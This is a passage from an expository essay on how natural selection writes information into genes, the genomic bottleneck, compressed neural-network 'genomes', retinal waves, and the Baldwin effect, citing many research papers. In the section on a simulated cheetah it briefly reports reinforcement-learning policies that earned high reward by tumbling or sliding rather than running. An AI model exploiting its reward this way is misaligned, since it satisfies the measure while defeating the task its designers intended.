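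They prove that the information a population gains in one generation can't exceed *kNC*, where *N* is the population size and *C* measures how far differences in fitness make the choice of parents depart from a random draw. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Population size matters because selection can bias the choice of parents for each of the *N* members of the next generation.

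Strong selection yields far less information than the bound allows. If the cliff population had a million members, the differences in fitness over the 131 generations would allow about 75,000 bits, but the population would gain only ten. Strong selection mostly makes the variant spread faster, whereas the lasting information depends only on where the population ends up. In the most extreme case, only a single carrier breeds, so its variant takes over in one generation and the population gains one bit per unit of *C*. Very weak selection slightly raises the chance that the variant will eventually take over, which can yield up to *N* bits per unit. According to Hledík and colleagues, earlier limits such as Kimura's were much stricter because they came from models that left out chance.

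Weak selection also maintains information at the lowest cost of selection. Mutation constantly erodes the information in a population, so selection has to keep restoring it. Under strong selection, a site with two variants holds at most one bit, and selection has to remove every harmful mutation that arises, even though most would have disappeared by chance. Under weak selection, the whole population usually carries the same variant for a long time, and during that time there are no differences in fitness and no cost. When both variants are present, selection makes the fitter one slightly more likely to take over. Each site then holds very little information, but more than *N* times as much per unit of cost as a strongly selected site.

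Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 such sites, all affecting one trait. Each site held only about 0.088 bits, but together they held 88 bits about the trait, and this required 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. If a goat's wariness of edges depends on many genes of small effect, selection could therefore control it quite precisely without strongly favouring any one gene.

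Under the bound, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some later selection probably reversed earlier gains.

### The argument for 25 megabytes

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, tried to calculate how much meaningful DNA selection can maintain in a mammal. His blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* assumes that selection eliminates roughly half of each generation, which provides about one bit of information per generation.

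Yudkowsky then used an old principle, "one mutation, one death". A mutation that is always lethal kills its first carrier, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 can spread to about 10,000 animals before one of them dies of it. Each mutation eventually causes one death, so protecting a slightly useful piece of DNA takes as much selection as protecting a vital one. Mammals miscopy about one in 100 million bases, the chemical letters of DNA, per generation. He concluded that selection could protect no more than about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

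Yudkowsky's own simulation didn't support his claim that the number of bases selection can maintain is proportional to 1 ÷ *m*, where *m* is the mutation rate per base. Wei Dai, one of his readers, rewrote the program and found that the number was proportional to 1 ÷ *m*². At a mutation rate of 0.005, for example, selection should protect 200 bases according to Yudkowsky's argument, but about 947 of the 1,000 in the simulation stayed intact.

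According to Yudkowsky's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, the mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so some offspring get many harmful mutations and others get few. If offspring carry an average of *n* harmful mutations, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √*n*, and losing the worse half removes roughly that many mutations per animal. A genome with *G* meaningful bases and a mutation rate of *m* per base acquires *Gm* new mutations per generation, while selection can remove up to about √*G*. The two balance when *G* is about 1 ÷ *m*². For mammals, that would be 10^16 bases, millions of times more than the human genome contains, so mutation would no longer set the limit.

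The original argument works better for organisms without sex. When another reader ran the simulation with a mutation rate of 0.1, selection maintained 6 bits with asexual reproduction and 20 with random mating, compared with the 10 that Yudkowsky's argument predicts. Hledík and colleagues report that populations without recombination can't maintain much more than 1 ÷ *m* bits, however strong the selection.

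The inverse-square result is probably too generous for real mammals, though. In the simulation, selection always eliminated exactly the worst half, and every base was inherited independently of its neighbours. In nature, many deaths are due to chance, and genes that lie close together tend to be inherited together.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected instead that an error-correcting code, which stores data with enough redundancy to repair copying mistakes, could in principle protect any number of bases. Yudkowsky's limit therefore also assumes that evolution never found such a code, which Aaronson thought was probably true.

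Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation but still expected some limit, noting that humans have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes. That count is weak evidence that the total amount of information is small, because much of the meaningful DNA may control when and where cells use those genes. The amount of information that selection maintains in any real genome, as opposed to the amount the genome could store, remains an open question.

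### Where the channel fails

Some dangers leave no information in genes because they don't make one variant outbreed another. A rockfall that kills cautious and careless goats alike is an example, and so is anything that kills only animals too old to breed or raise young.

A danger can also be too rare for selection to write much information about it into genes. Suppose a cliff kills one in a million of the animals that don't avoid it, in a population of 10,000. By the approximation that Hledík and colleagues use for weak selection, the average frequency of the avoidance gene would shift from 50% to about 50.5%, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information. In a population of ten million, selection from the same cliff could write nearly a full bit.

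The small population does so badly because of genetic drift, the random change in frequencies as some animals happen to leave more offspring than others. Drift can also eliminate a very useful variant while it is rare. By standard calculations, a single carrier with the advantage in the cliff example has about a one-in-five chance of founding a lasting line. The example avoided this problem by starting with many carriers in a large population.

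Changes in the environment can erase what selection has recorded. If the cliff population moved to a plain where wariness of every ditch left carriers with 10% fewer offspring, each generation there would subtract the 0.152 bits of log-odds that each generation at the cliff had added. After another 131 generations, carriers would be back to one in 1,000, despite the offspring lost during both changes.

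Genes therefore hold something like a running total of past selection rather than a history of it. Shalizi's analysis of fluctuating environments implies that selection favours whatever does best over the long run and reduces diversity in the process. That loss matters if conditions change again, because once the last animal without the avoidance gene has died, selection can't bring back the bolder behaviour until a new mutation supplies it.

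## How can a small genome specify a large brain?

Selection changes genes, but a gene can affect what a goat does at a cliff edge only by affecting how the goat develops. Much of what an animal can do depends on which of its neurons are connected and how strongly. A large brain has far too many connections for the genome to list.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the genome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The genome has about 100 million bases, which can hold about 200 million bits. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a table with a row and a column for each neuron has about 91,000 entries. Even if each entry took several bits, to record the strength of a connection as well as its existence, the genome could hold hundreds of copies of the table.

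The human genome has about 3 billion bases and can hold at most 6 billion bits. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 10 billion neurons. Most pairs of neurons don't connect, so listing only the connections that exist takes fewer bits than recording every pair. Each entry in the list would still have to identify a neuron, which takes about 33 bits when there are 10 billion. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the list would need at least 10^15 bits, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The gap is probably wider still, because selection may maintain much less information than the genome could store.

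The genome is too small to list every connection in an arbitrarily wired large brain, but it could still specify precise wiring, because some very large patterns have short descriptions. In a given environment, a genome of 6 billion bits can specify at most 2^6,000,000,000 different brains, which is a tiny fraction of the possible ways to wire a cortex.

### Wiring rules

The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Other rules depend on molecules on cell surfaces that guide growing nerve fibres to their targets. Many brain regions also repeat the same small column of cells, so one set of instructions can specify them all. The genome therefore works as a compressed description of the brain, which development decodes by applying the rules.

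Simple rules of this kind can build repeated structures such as those in the retina. Shuvaev and colleagues doubt that repetition alone could encode more specialized knowledge, such as a rat's innate fear of the smell of foxes. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues give another example of inherited specialized behaviour. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an emergency exit, while closely related deer mice dig simpler burrows without one. Oldfield pups raised from birth by deer mice still dug burrows like those of their genetic parents.

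Lachi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers blocked all neural activity in fish during development. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. They couldn't have learned from any of their senses while the activity was blocked, so they were deprived of far more than animals reared in the dark. So at least some useful wiring can develop from molecular rules alone.

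### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial neural networks to find out how short a description of a working network can be. The larger p-network (for "phenotype") performs the task. A much smaller g-network represents the genome, and its output sets the p-network's weights.

The first p-network classified images of handwritten digits. It had 784 input units (one for each pixel), 800 units in a middle layer, and ten output units (one for each digit). Every unit had a ten-bit label, in which each bit stood for the presence or absence of a molecular tag on a neuron. An input unit's label gave its pixel's row in five bits and its column in the other five.

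To set one weight, the researchers fed the labels of two units into a g-network and used its output as the weight between them. They did this for every pair of connected units to fill in the whole p-network, which had 636,010 adjustable numbers. The genome consisted of three small g-networks with a total of between 613 and 1,973 numbers. That was too few to store every weight separately, so the g-networks could reproduce only weights that followed from the labels in some fairly regular way.

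Training ran for 500 rounds, each representing a generation. In each round, the researchers trained the p-network on 10,000 images, then trained the g-networks to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. Finally, they replaced the p-network's weights with the g-networks' approximation and started the next round from there. Each replacement lost whatever the g-networks couldn't reproduce, so over many rounds the process favoured weights that both performed well and had a short description.

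The goal was to minimize the following quantity:

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

Here *E₀* is the p-network's error before any training of its own, *H* is the amount of information in the genome *G*, and λ is the weight given to *H*. In practice, the researchers chose a genome size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

They also compressed a nine-layer p-network that classified colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images in ten categories such as aeroplanes and cats. In both tasks, a network with random weights gets about 10% right. Full training without compression raised accuracy to 98% for the digits and 89% for the photographs.

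| Task | Numbers in the genome | Compression | Correct before any training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% |
| Digits | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% |
| Digits | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% |
| Photographs | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% |
| Photographs | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% |
| Photographs | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its performance before training fell to chance. The g-networks must therefore have captured which weight belonged where, not just the weights' typical sizes.

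The size of the genome doesn't account for everything the p-networks inherited, though. The labels for the pixels already contained the layout of the image. The photograph network was also convolutional, which means it applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. Engineers chose this design because it suits images, so the g-networks didn't have to supply that inductive bias, as a real genome would.

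### Video games and a simulated cheetah

Animals rarely get labelled examples, so Shuvaev and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. They trained a p-network with about 3.3 million weights to play BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships, using the score as the reward. Before any training of its own, a network generated from a genome 492 times smaller played almost as well as the trained one, and performance stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression. Results for Space Invaders were similar. But in BeamRider, full training only doubled the score, so the genome had less skill to capture than the compression ratio might suggest.

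One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns a reward for running forward and loses some of it for using force. Ordinary training often produced networks that earned a high reward by making the cheetah tumble on its head or slide on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran in the conventional way from its first episode.

The researchers then raised gravity by 50%. The compressed network ran badly at first but improved within several hundred episodes, while the uncompressed network improved much more slowly. They suggest that the odd techniques worked only under the original gravity, so the uncompressed network first had to unlearn them. Compression may have made such techniques less likely because the techniques depend on details that a short description has to leave out. This explanation is plausible, but the compression was very mild, and the learning curves for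 the original task come from only four training runs.

### Limits of the method

The compressed networks started with more ability, but they didn't learn faster. When Shuvaev and colleagues shifted the learning curves for the photograph task to account for the head start, they lined up with the curve for a network started from random weights.

A head start can still matter a great deal to an animal that has to survive its first days. The researchers model this with animals whose chance of survival depends on how often they classify digits correctly. Within several dozen generations, animals born with the compressed network replace those that have to learn everything. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why many mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

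They had also hoped that compression would extract features useful for other tasks. To test this, they trained the network with the digit genome to classify pictures of clothing. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights. They suspected the digits were so simple that the genome had captured only features specific to digits.

Transfer from the CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better. Copying the trained weights cut the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one. The network generated from the compressed genome did just as well, although the genome contained 92 times fewer numbers than the weights.

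The advantage came from the early layers. With only the first layer transferred, the network with compressed weights took about 3.2 passes to reach 50% correct, while the one with directly transferred weights took 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers of an image network generally detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for most pictures, while the last layers distinguish the particular categories. A genome that specifies too much detail about one environment can therefore be a handicap in another.

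The method departs most seriously from biology by passing learned weights back to the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues compare this to Lamarckian evolution and call it biologically unrealistic, but they argue that its net effect resembles that of Darwinian evolution. They cite the Baldwin effect, in which learning guides selection so that what was learned can become partly inborn.

The g-networks were still trained with far more information than natural selection provides. In the digit task, each round corrected them against about 120,000 target weights, which specified the wiring directly. Natural selection acts only on outcomes, and at the cliff it added at most 0.15 bits per generation. The experiments are good evidence that short descriptions of capable networks exist, but they don't show that selection could find them.

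It's also unclear how far the results extend to large brains. A network of *N* neurons needs only about log2(*N*) tags to give each neuron a unique label, so 34 tags would be enough for 10 billion neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible g-network therefore grows very slowly with brain size. But a g-network that small may not be able to produce useful connections between the neurons. The highest compression the team tried was about 4,000-fold, far less than a human cortex would need.

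### Random wiring and repeated modules

In the model described so far, a given genome always produces the same network, but real development involves chance, and animals with the same genes don't end up with identical brains. Lachi and colleagues therefore built a model in which the genome sorts neurons into cell types and records, for each pair of types, the average weight of a connection and how much the weights vary. Development then draws each individual weight at random from that distribution.

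This model did worse than the earlier one at low compression, because the training method kept the variation from shrinking to zero. It did better at high compression, on both digits and photographs. Lachi and colleagues suggest that chance in development may be especially useful to animals with large brains, whose genomes have to compress the most.

Random wiring also makes individuals differ. The researchers generated 100 networks from one genome to control a simulated four-legged "ant", then tested each with normal legs and with longer ones. Some networks did much better with one body than with the other. This variation could help a population survive a sudden change, since some individuals may suit the new conditions, but those individuals didn't inherit their advantage and can't pass it on.

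Another way to shorten the description is to copy parts that already work. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from identical modules, much as evolution can duplicate genes and reuse the structures they help to build. In one task, a network read a stream of ones and zeros and reported whether the last *n* digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Each new module handled a slightly longer stretch of digits.

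A g-network generated the connections between modules from the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module's position in the chain. When the researchers trained these connections directly, the number of weights to learn grew with every module. Linking 39 modules of 80 neurons each takes about 243,000 weights. With the g-network, the number of trainable values stayed almost constant as the chain grew. With small modules, the generated connections also withstood random disturbances better than directly trained ones.

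Hamidi and colleagues calculated how the g-network's values affected the final error and adjusted each value accordingly, instead of copying learned weights into the network as Shuvaev and colleagues did. This avoids one Lamarckian step, but natural selection can't use such a calculation either. The finished wiring also couldn't perform the task on its own, because the connections that read out the answer still had to be trained.

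### Training before the eyes open

A genome can make the young nervous system produce activity from which connections form, instead of specifying the connections themselves. The best-studied example is the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Before an animal can see, bursts of activity spread across its retina about once a minute. These retinal waves occur in turtles, chicks, cats and monkeys, among others. According to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*, they begin in mice a few days before birth and pass through three stages, each with its own mechanism. Mice open their eyes about two weeks after birth.

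Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, studied retinal waves in mice between eight and eleven days old. At that age, the waves tend to travel from the side of the retina nearest the temple towards the side nearest the nose. Because the lens reverses the image, a scene sweeps across the retina in the same direction when an animal moves forward. When the researchers disrupted this directional bias, neurons in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, became less selective for the direction of motion.

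Such waves could save a genome a great deal of information. If neurons strengthen connections that are often active together, one bias in the direction of the waves could tune a very large number of connections without the genome specifying any of them. The waves also reflect how a scene flows past a moving animal, before any scene has reached the eye. Presumably this pattern arose through selection, because mice whose waves ran this way saw better when their eyes opened.

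*Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* (Griswold and Van Hooser, 2025) describes this stage of development as dependent on activity but not on experience. The knowledge it produces therefore counts as innate, even though it forms by a process much like learning.

Different features of the waves appear to shape different parts of the wiring. Nearby cells in the retina tend to fire together, which helps the brain form an orderly map of the visual field. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* (2017) describes mice whose waves were so small that only nearby cells fired together. The map was normal in the part of the superior colliculus that receives input from one eye, but the inputs from the two eyes didn't separate properly. That separation seems to need activity that spreads across much of one eye at a time.

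Later work has complicated the explanation of motion detection. In *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction selectivity*, Tiriac, Bistrong and colleagues (2022) found that cells in the mouse retina respond to particular directions of motion by the time the eyes open, and that rearing mice in the dark makes little difference. In mutant mice with about 80% fewer retinal waves in the first week after birth, the retina lost almost all of its selectivity for horizontal motion but kept its selectivity for vertical motion.

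The later waves had their normal directional bias in the mutants, so that bias alone can't produce horizontal selectivity in the retina. This doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues, whose result concerned the superior colliculus. The earlier waves, or the receptor missing in the mutants, must contribute in some other way, but Tiriac and colleagues couldn't determine how. Vertical selectivity may depend on molecular gradients, which would be closer to the labels in Shuvaev and colleagues' model. According to *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (2024), neither waves nor vision organizes the retina's sensitivity to the orientation of lines.

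Experiments with artificial networks can separate the effect of the waves from that of the genes. *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction in natural scenes* (May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva, 2024) trained networks to predict the next frame of a film from the previous ten. It trained some networks first on simulated retinal waves, then trained all of them on either a simulation of what a mouse would see as it ran down a corridor or films from a camera attached to a cat's head.

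The networks that had trained on waves predicted the corridor films better before seeing any of them, and then learned faster. Their advantage lasted for a while even when the waves replaced part of the training on films, so it wasn't just due to extra practice, but it disappeared with enough training. Shuffling the weights after wave training removed the benefit, which shows that the networks had learned something more specific than a good range of weights.

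However, waves without a directional bias worked almost as well, and so did moving squares. The important feature was apparently a clear edge moving across the image. The networks learned by a method that real neurons probably don't use, so this result doesn't show that direction is unimportant in mice.

Real images aren't necessarily a good substitute for retinal waves. Griswold and Van Hooser opened the eyes of young ferrets early and found that neurons in the visual cortex developed abnormal responses. Tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus* have no retinal waves, but they start swimming early in development, and Tiriac and colleagues note that the flow of the scene past their eyes helps organize their visual maps. A mouse with closed eyes can't get that information from its surroundings, so its retina has to generate a substitute.

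Waves that imitate forward motion could prepare an animal to notice when the visual flow disappears at a drop. But they contain no information about falling, so the connection between seeing the flow disappear and stopping has to come from somewhere else.

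## What is best inherited: the behaviour, the goal or the ability to learn?

Natural selection could connect the sight of a drop to a goat's behaviour in several ways. The goat could inherit a reflex that stops its legs whenever the ground ahead falls away. It could inherit a dislike of edges and learn for itself which movements avoid that feeling. Or it could inherit only a learning rule, which determines how the connections in its brain change with experience, and have to learn about edges along with everything else.

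A reflex works at the first edge the goat meets, but every edge triggers it, including ledges the goat could easily jump down from. Displeasure at edges doesn't dictate any particular movement, so it remains useful as the goat's legs grow. The goat has to feel it before stepping off, though, and the genes have to connect it to whatever in the brain registers an edge, which is difficult if the brain must first learn to recognize one. A learning rule suits the widest range of surroundings, but a goat that inherits nothing else has to learn about drops from other goats or from falls, and it can't learn from a fall that kills it.

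The choice isn't final, because a behaviour that one generation has to learn can become inborn in a later one.

### How learning guides selection

Some behaviours are useful only when all their parts are in place. The philosopher Papineau points out that it is hard to see how selection could make such a behaviour inborn, because the gene for each part brings no advantage until an animal has all the others. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could help selection do this. An animal that inherits some of the parts and learns the rest gets the benefit of the whole behaviour. Its descendants do better still if they inherit more of the parts, because they have less to learn. Over many generations, selection can therefore make the behaviour inborn, even though nothing an animal learns passes into its genes.

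*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) tested this Baldwin effect in a simulation. Each animal has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network helps only if all 20 are set correctly. A separate gene controls each connection and comes in three forms: one fixes the connection correctly, one fixes it wrongly, and one leaves a switch for the animal to set by learning. The animal learns by repeatedly setting all its switches at random, and it keeps the right combination if it finds it.

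Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the remaining details. There are 1,000 animals, and each can make up to 1,000 trials in its life. At the start, half of the genes are learnable, a quarter are correct and a quarter are wrong. An animal that succeeds on trial *i* has this fitness:

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i) ÷ 1000

An animal born with the right network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. A single wrong gene makes success impossible. For animals without wrong genes, fitness depends on how much they have left to learn:

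| Learnable genes (the rest are correct) | Trials needed on average | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.39 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.87 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.14 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |

Without learning, an animal with 19 of its 20 genes correct would be no fitter than one with none correct. A graph of fitness against genes would be flat except for one peak, so selection could not favour animals close to it. With learning, fitness rises gradually towards the peak. An animal with ten correct and ten learnable genes has an average fitness of 7.87, and replacing one learnable gene with a correct one raises the average to 11.65. Selection can therefore favour each correct gene separately.

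The slope also makes the first success much easier to find. An animal with 20 genes fixed at random has one chance in 1,048,576 of being born with the right network. At the simulation's starting proportions, about three animals in 1,000 have no wrong genes, and roughly one in 1,800 of all animals finds the right settings within its lifetime, so a population of 1,000 would produce one about every two generations.

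According to Houghton (2024) in *Cooperation as well as learning*, wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, after only about 20,000 animals have lived. The search needs fewer animals but not fewer attempts, because 20,000 animals can make up to 20 million trials. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new animal, but can help the search almost as much.

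Learning also helps a good combination of genes survive mating. If an animal with 20 correct genes mates with a very different one, most of their offspring will have some genes from each parent and lose the combination. In the simulation, an animal with a good set of genes would have fewer than one good offspring on average without learning, but it has more than one with learning, because its offspring can learn to make up for some missing genes.

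The genes still receive only an outcome signal. The number of offspring depends on how early an animal succeeded, and nothing records how it set its switches. Hinton and Nowlan point out that copying learned settings into the genes would be very hard in a real animal, because it would mean working backwards through development to find which genetic changes would produce the same brain.

Cooperation can also create such a slope. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation in a population where every gene was either correct or wrong. Animals met in random groups of four, and a group succeeded if each of the 20 correct genes was present in at least one member. The average number of correct genes per animal rose quickly from six to 16, then slowly to nearly 20. Without cooperation, the population never found the full set.

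The Baldwin effect matters only if selection would otherwise have no small improvements to favour. In the cliff population described earlier, a single gene variant made an animal avoid edges and was useful from the start, so selection didn't need help from learning. If avoidance had required many separate changes to eyes, nerves and legs, none of them useful alone, learning could have made a large difference. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that they chose an extreme case, and that nobody knows how often real evolution faces adaptations that don't help until they are complete.

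### Why some genes stay learnable

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the Baldwin effect made only part of the network inborn. Once the wrong genes had gone, about 45% of the remaining genes were still learnable, and that share stopped falling. They explained this by weak selection. An animal with one learnable gene needs only two trials on average, so its fitness is 0.2% below the maximum.

Harvey showed that weak selection was only part of the explanation. In his 20 runs of the simulation, between 6% and 20% of the genes were still learnable after 500 generations. He tracked the genes of the first very successful animal and found that within about ten generations, they typically made up at least half of all the genes in the population. The animal's learnable genes spread along with its correct ones, an effect known as hitch-hiking. In 19 of the 20 runs, genetic drift then left at least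 one gene learnable in every animal.

Harvey couldn't reproduce the 45%. He suspected that the original program had a quirk, or that Hinton and Nowlan had meant their hand-drawn graph only as a rough guide. The right setting never changes in this simulation, so the usefulness of flexibility doesn't explain why a learnable gene persists. Where the right setting varies from one generation to the next, selection can favour leaving it to learning. Hinton and Nowlan consider this a good reason to have a learning mechanism, but a different one from the Baldwin effect.

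Hinton and Nowlan's animals lose only time when they make a mistake, but a mistake at a cliff can be fatal. Suppose each failed trial carried a 1% risk of death. An animal with one learnable gene would then die before succeeding about 1% of the time, a much larger penalty than the 0.2% for lost time. Selection would therefore be more likely to replace the last learnable genes with correct ones. But an animal with ten learnable genes would have only about a 9% chance of succeeding before it died, compared with 62% if failed trials were harmless. Danger makes it more valuable for a behaviour to be inborn, but it also shrinks the advantage that learning gives to animals with many learnable genes, which is what helps selection get there.

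### Inheriting a goal

Hinton and Nowlan's animals stop learning when they find the right network, so they must be able to recognize it. Hinton and Nowlan say in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the experimenters supplied it by deciding when learning had succeeded. A real animal has to judge success by feelings such as pleasure and pain, or something like them, which must roughly match what helps it to leave offspring. An animal might learn some of its goals, but it would need another standard for choosing them. To avoid an infinite regress, it must inherit at least one standard.

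Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let such standards evolve. Their simulated animals live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to escape, trees to shelter in and walls to avoid. Each animal's genes specify two neural networks. The action network chooses the animal's movements, starting from inherited weights that change as the animal learns. The evaluation network uses what the animal senses to rate how good its situation is, as a single number, and its weights stay fixed for life.

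Together, the two networks allow reinforcement learning without an outside reward. When the evaluation changes from one moment to the next, training makes the animal's last action more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose and less likely if it fell. An animal whose evaluation network gave a low score to the sight of a carnivore would therefore learn to move away, even if it had not inherited a tendency to do so. A similar network could make an animal learn to turn back from edges.

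Populations with both evolution and learning were more successful at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, note that the original experiment included no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. They rebuilt the world and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps, to measure how long the population lasted:

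| Version | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution alone | 837 |

In the rebuild, combining evolution and learning again worked best, but adding evolution to learning extended survival by only 6%, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The short runs left selection little time to work, so they are a weak test of what evolution could eventually contribute.

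The design of the controller made a bigger difference. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations with both evolution and learning lasted 1,277 steps on average. Those with learning alone lasted 1,149 steps, longer than populations with neural networks lasted with both. The researchers chose the form of the rules, so this inductive bias did not come from selection in the simulated world. *Learning and evolution* (Pagliuca, 2023) reports that, after more than three decades, researchers still disagree about whether combining evolution and learning generally beats evolution alone. It finds that the answer depends on conditions such as noise during learning and selection.

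Ackley and Littman also followed one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit to see when each inherited network mattered. They compared how fast different genes changed, since selection removes most changes to genes that matter. Early on, the genes for evaluating plants changed least, which suggests that animals survived by inheriting a liking for plants and learning to approach them. Later, the genes for acting on plants became more stable than those for evaluating them, so approaching plants had become largely inborn. This is the Baldwin effect, but here an evolved goal guided the learning.

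That population eventually died out, partly because of what Ackley and Littman called shielding. In shielding, one well-adapted part of an animal keeps selection from removing the faults of another. If animals already flee from carnivores by reflex, for example, a mutation that makes carnivores seem pleasant may do little harm at first. It can then spread by drift and do harm later, when learning begins to undo the reflex.

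### Useful distortions

An inherited goal needn't match fitness exactly. Batali and Grundy thought that Ackley and Littman had made evaluation fairly easy, because their evaluation network received direct signals of the animal's health and energy. In Batali and Grundy's own simulations, nothing in the input marked which features mattered for fitness. Each world had 16 possible states and four actions, and each state raised fitness, lowered it or left it unchanged.

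In some of these worlds, the animals evolved evaluations that were fairly accurate but systematically distorted. The distortions often made the animals behave better, by exploiting regularities in the world or by making its important features easier to learn. In some populations, behaviour also shifted from learned to inborn, as Baldwin had predicted. Whether this happened depended on the world and on how Batali and Grundy had built the animals.

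Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied the question more directly in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They kept the learning method fixed and searched many possible rewards for those that gave the learner the highest lifetime fitness. In one of their worlds, the learner couldn't eat while it was thirsty, but its fitness depended only on how much time it spent not hungry. The best reward still took thirst into account as well as hunger. A learner with unlimited time and ability could work out for itself that it must drink to be able to eat, but a limited learner does better if its reward already reflects this.

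Fitness itself would be a very poor reward for teaching a goat to avoid cliffs. It doesn't drop as the goat approaches the edge, and by the time it does, the goat can no longer learn. An inborn displeasure at edges comes early enough to change the goat's next step. It will sometimes keep the goat away from good grass on a safe ledge, but that does much less harm than a fall. A programmer faces a similar choice when deciding what to reward in reinforcement learning, as in the small grid with a cliff that a later section works through.

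The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such arrangements as two nested processes. The outer one is slow and wasteful but works from the outcome that matters, such as death or bankruptcy. The inner one is faster but can pursue the wrong goal. The essay's example is a business that learns only whether it has gone bankrupt. It gets one bit of feedback for millions of decisions, so it can't tell which decision was at fault. An inborn displeasure gives an animal feedback on individual steps. Evolution, the outer process, corrects that displeasure only when animals with a bad version of it leave fewer offspring.

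### When learning keeps knowledge out of the genes

*Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026) found that one kind of machine evolution more often does the opposite of what the Baldwin effect can suggest, which is that whatever animals keep having to learn will eventually become inborn. The paper used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by repeatedly selecting, recombining and mutating them. In Le's version, each program's output goes to a separate learner, such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The learner trains from scratch for every program, and no program inherits what a learner has found. Selection depends on the learner's answer, so one can compare a program's performance by itself, which Le calls innate performance, with its performance after learning.

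Le tested nine problems, each with six kinds of learner and with no learner, and ran each of the 63 combinations 30 times. Innate performance came to match performance after learning in only four combinations. Three of those had no learner, so innate and final performance were the same by definition. In 44 combinations, the gap between innate and learned performance widened over the generations.

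In one problem, the system had to report whether the number of negative inputs, out of four, was even or odd. With a random forest attached, accuracy after learning rose from 71% to 100% over 100 generations. The accuracy of the best program on its own fell from 71% to 39%, which is worse than guessing.

A program can be very useful to a learner even if its output is far from the answer. Suppose each input is 1 or −1, and the task is to tell whether an even number of the four relevant inputs are negative. A program that adds up those four inputs gives −4, 0 or 4 if the number is even, and −2 or 2 if it is odd. The total is a poor answer by itself, but a random forest can easily learn which totals mean "even". To give the answer itself, the program would have to multiply all four inputs together, which is harder to evolve. Once the learner can do this part of the work, selection no longer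 favours programs that do it.

This is also a kind of shielding. Le draws on work by Giles Mayley, who argued in 1996 that learning has two opposite effects on evolution. It gives evolution a gradual path towards an ability, but it also hides the differences between animals born with the ability and animals that have to learn it. The ability becomes inborn only if having to learn it lowers fitness enough to outweigh the second effect. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, every extra trial lowers an animal's fitness, whereas Le's programs are not penalised for relying on the learner.

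The Baldwin effect also appears outside Hinton and Nowlan's very artificial example. *The rise and fall of learning*, by Watson and Wiles, describes an evolving population of neural networks that plainly shows it. Their simulation also lets the learning rate evolve, which sets how much a network changes in response to experience.

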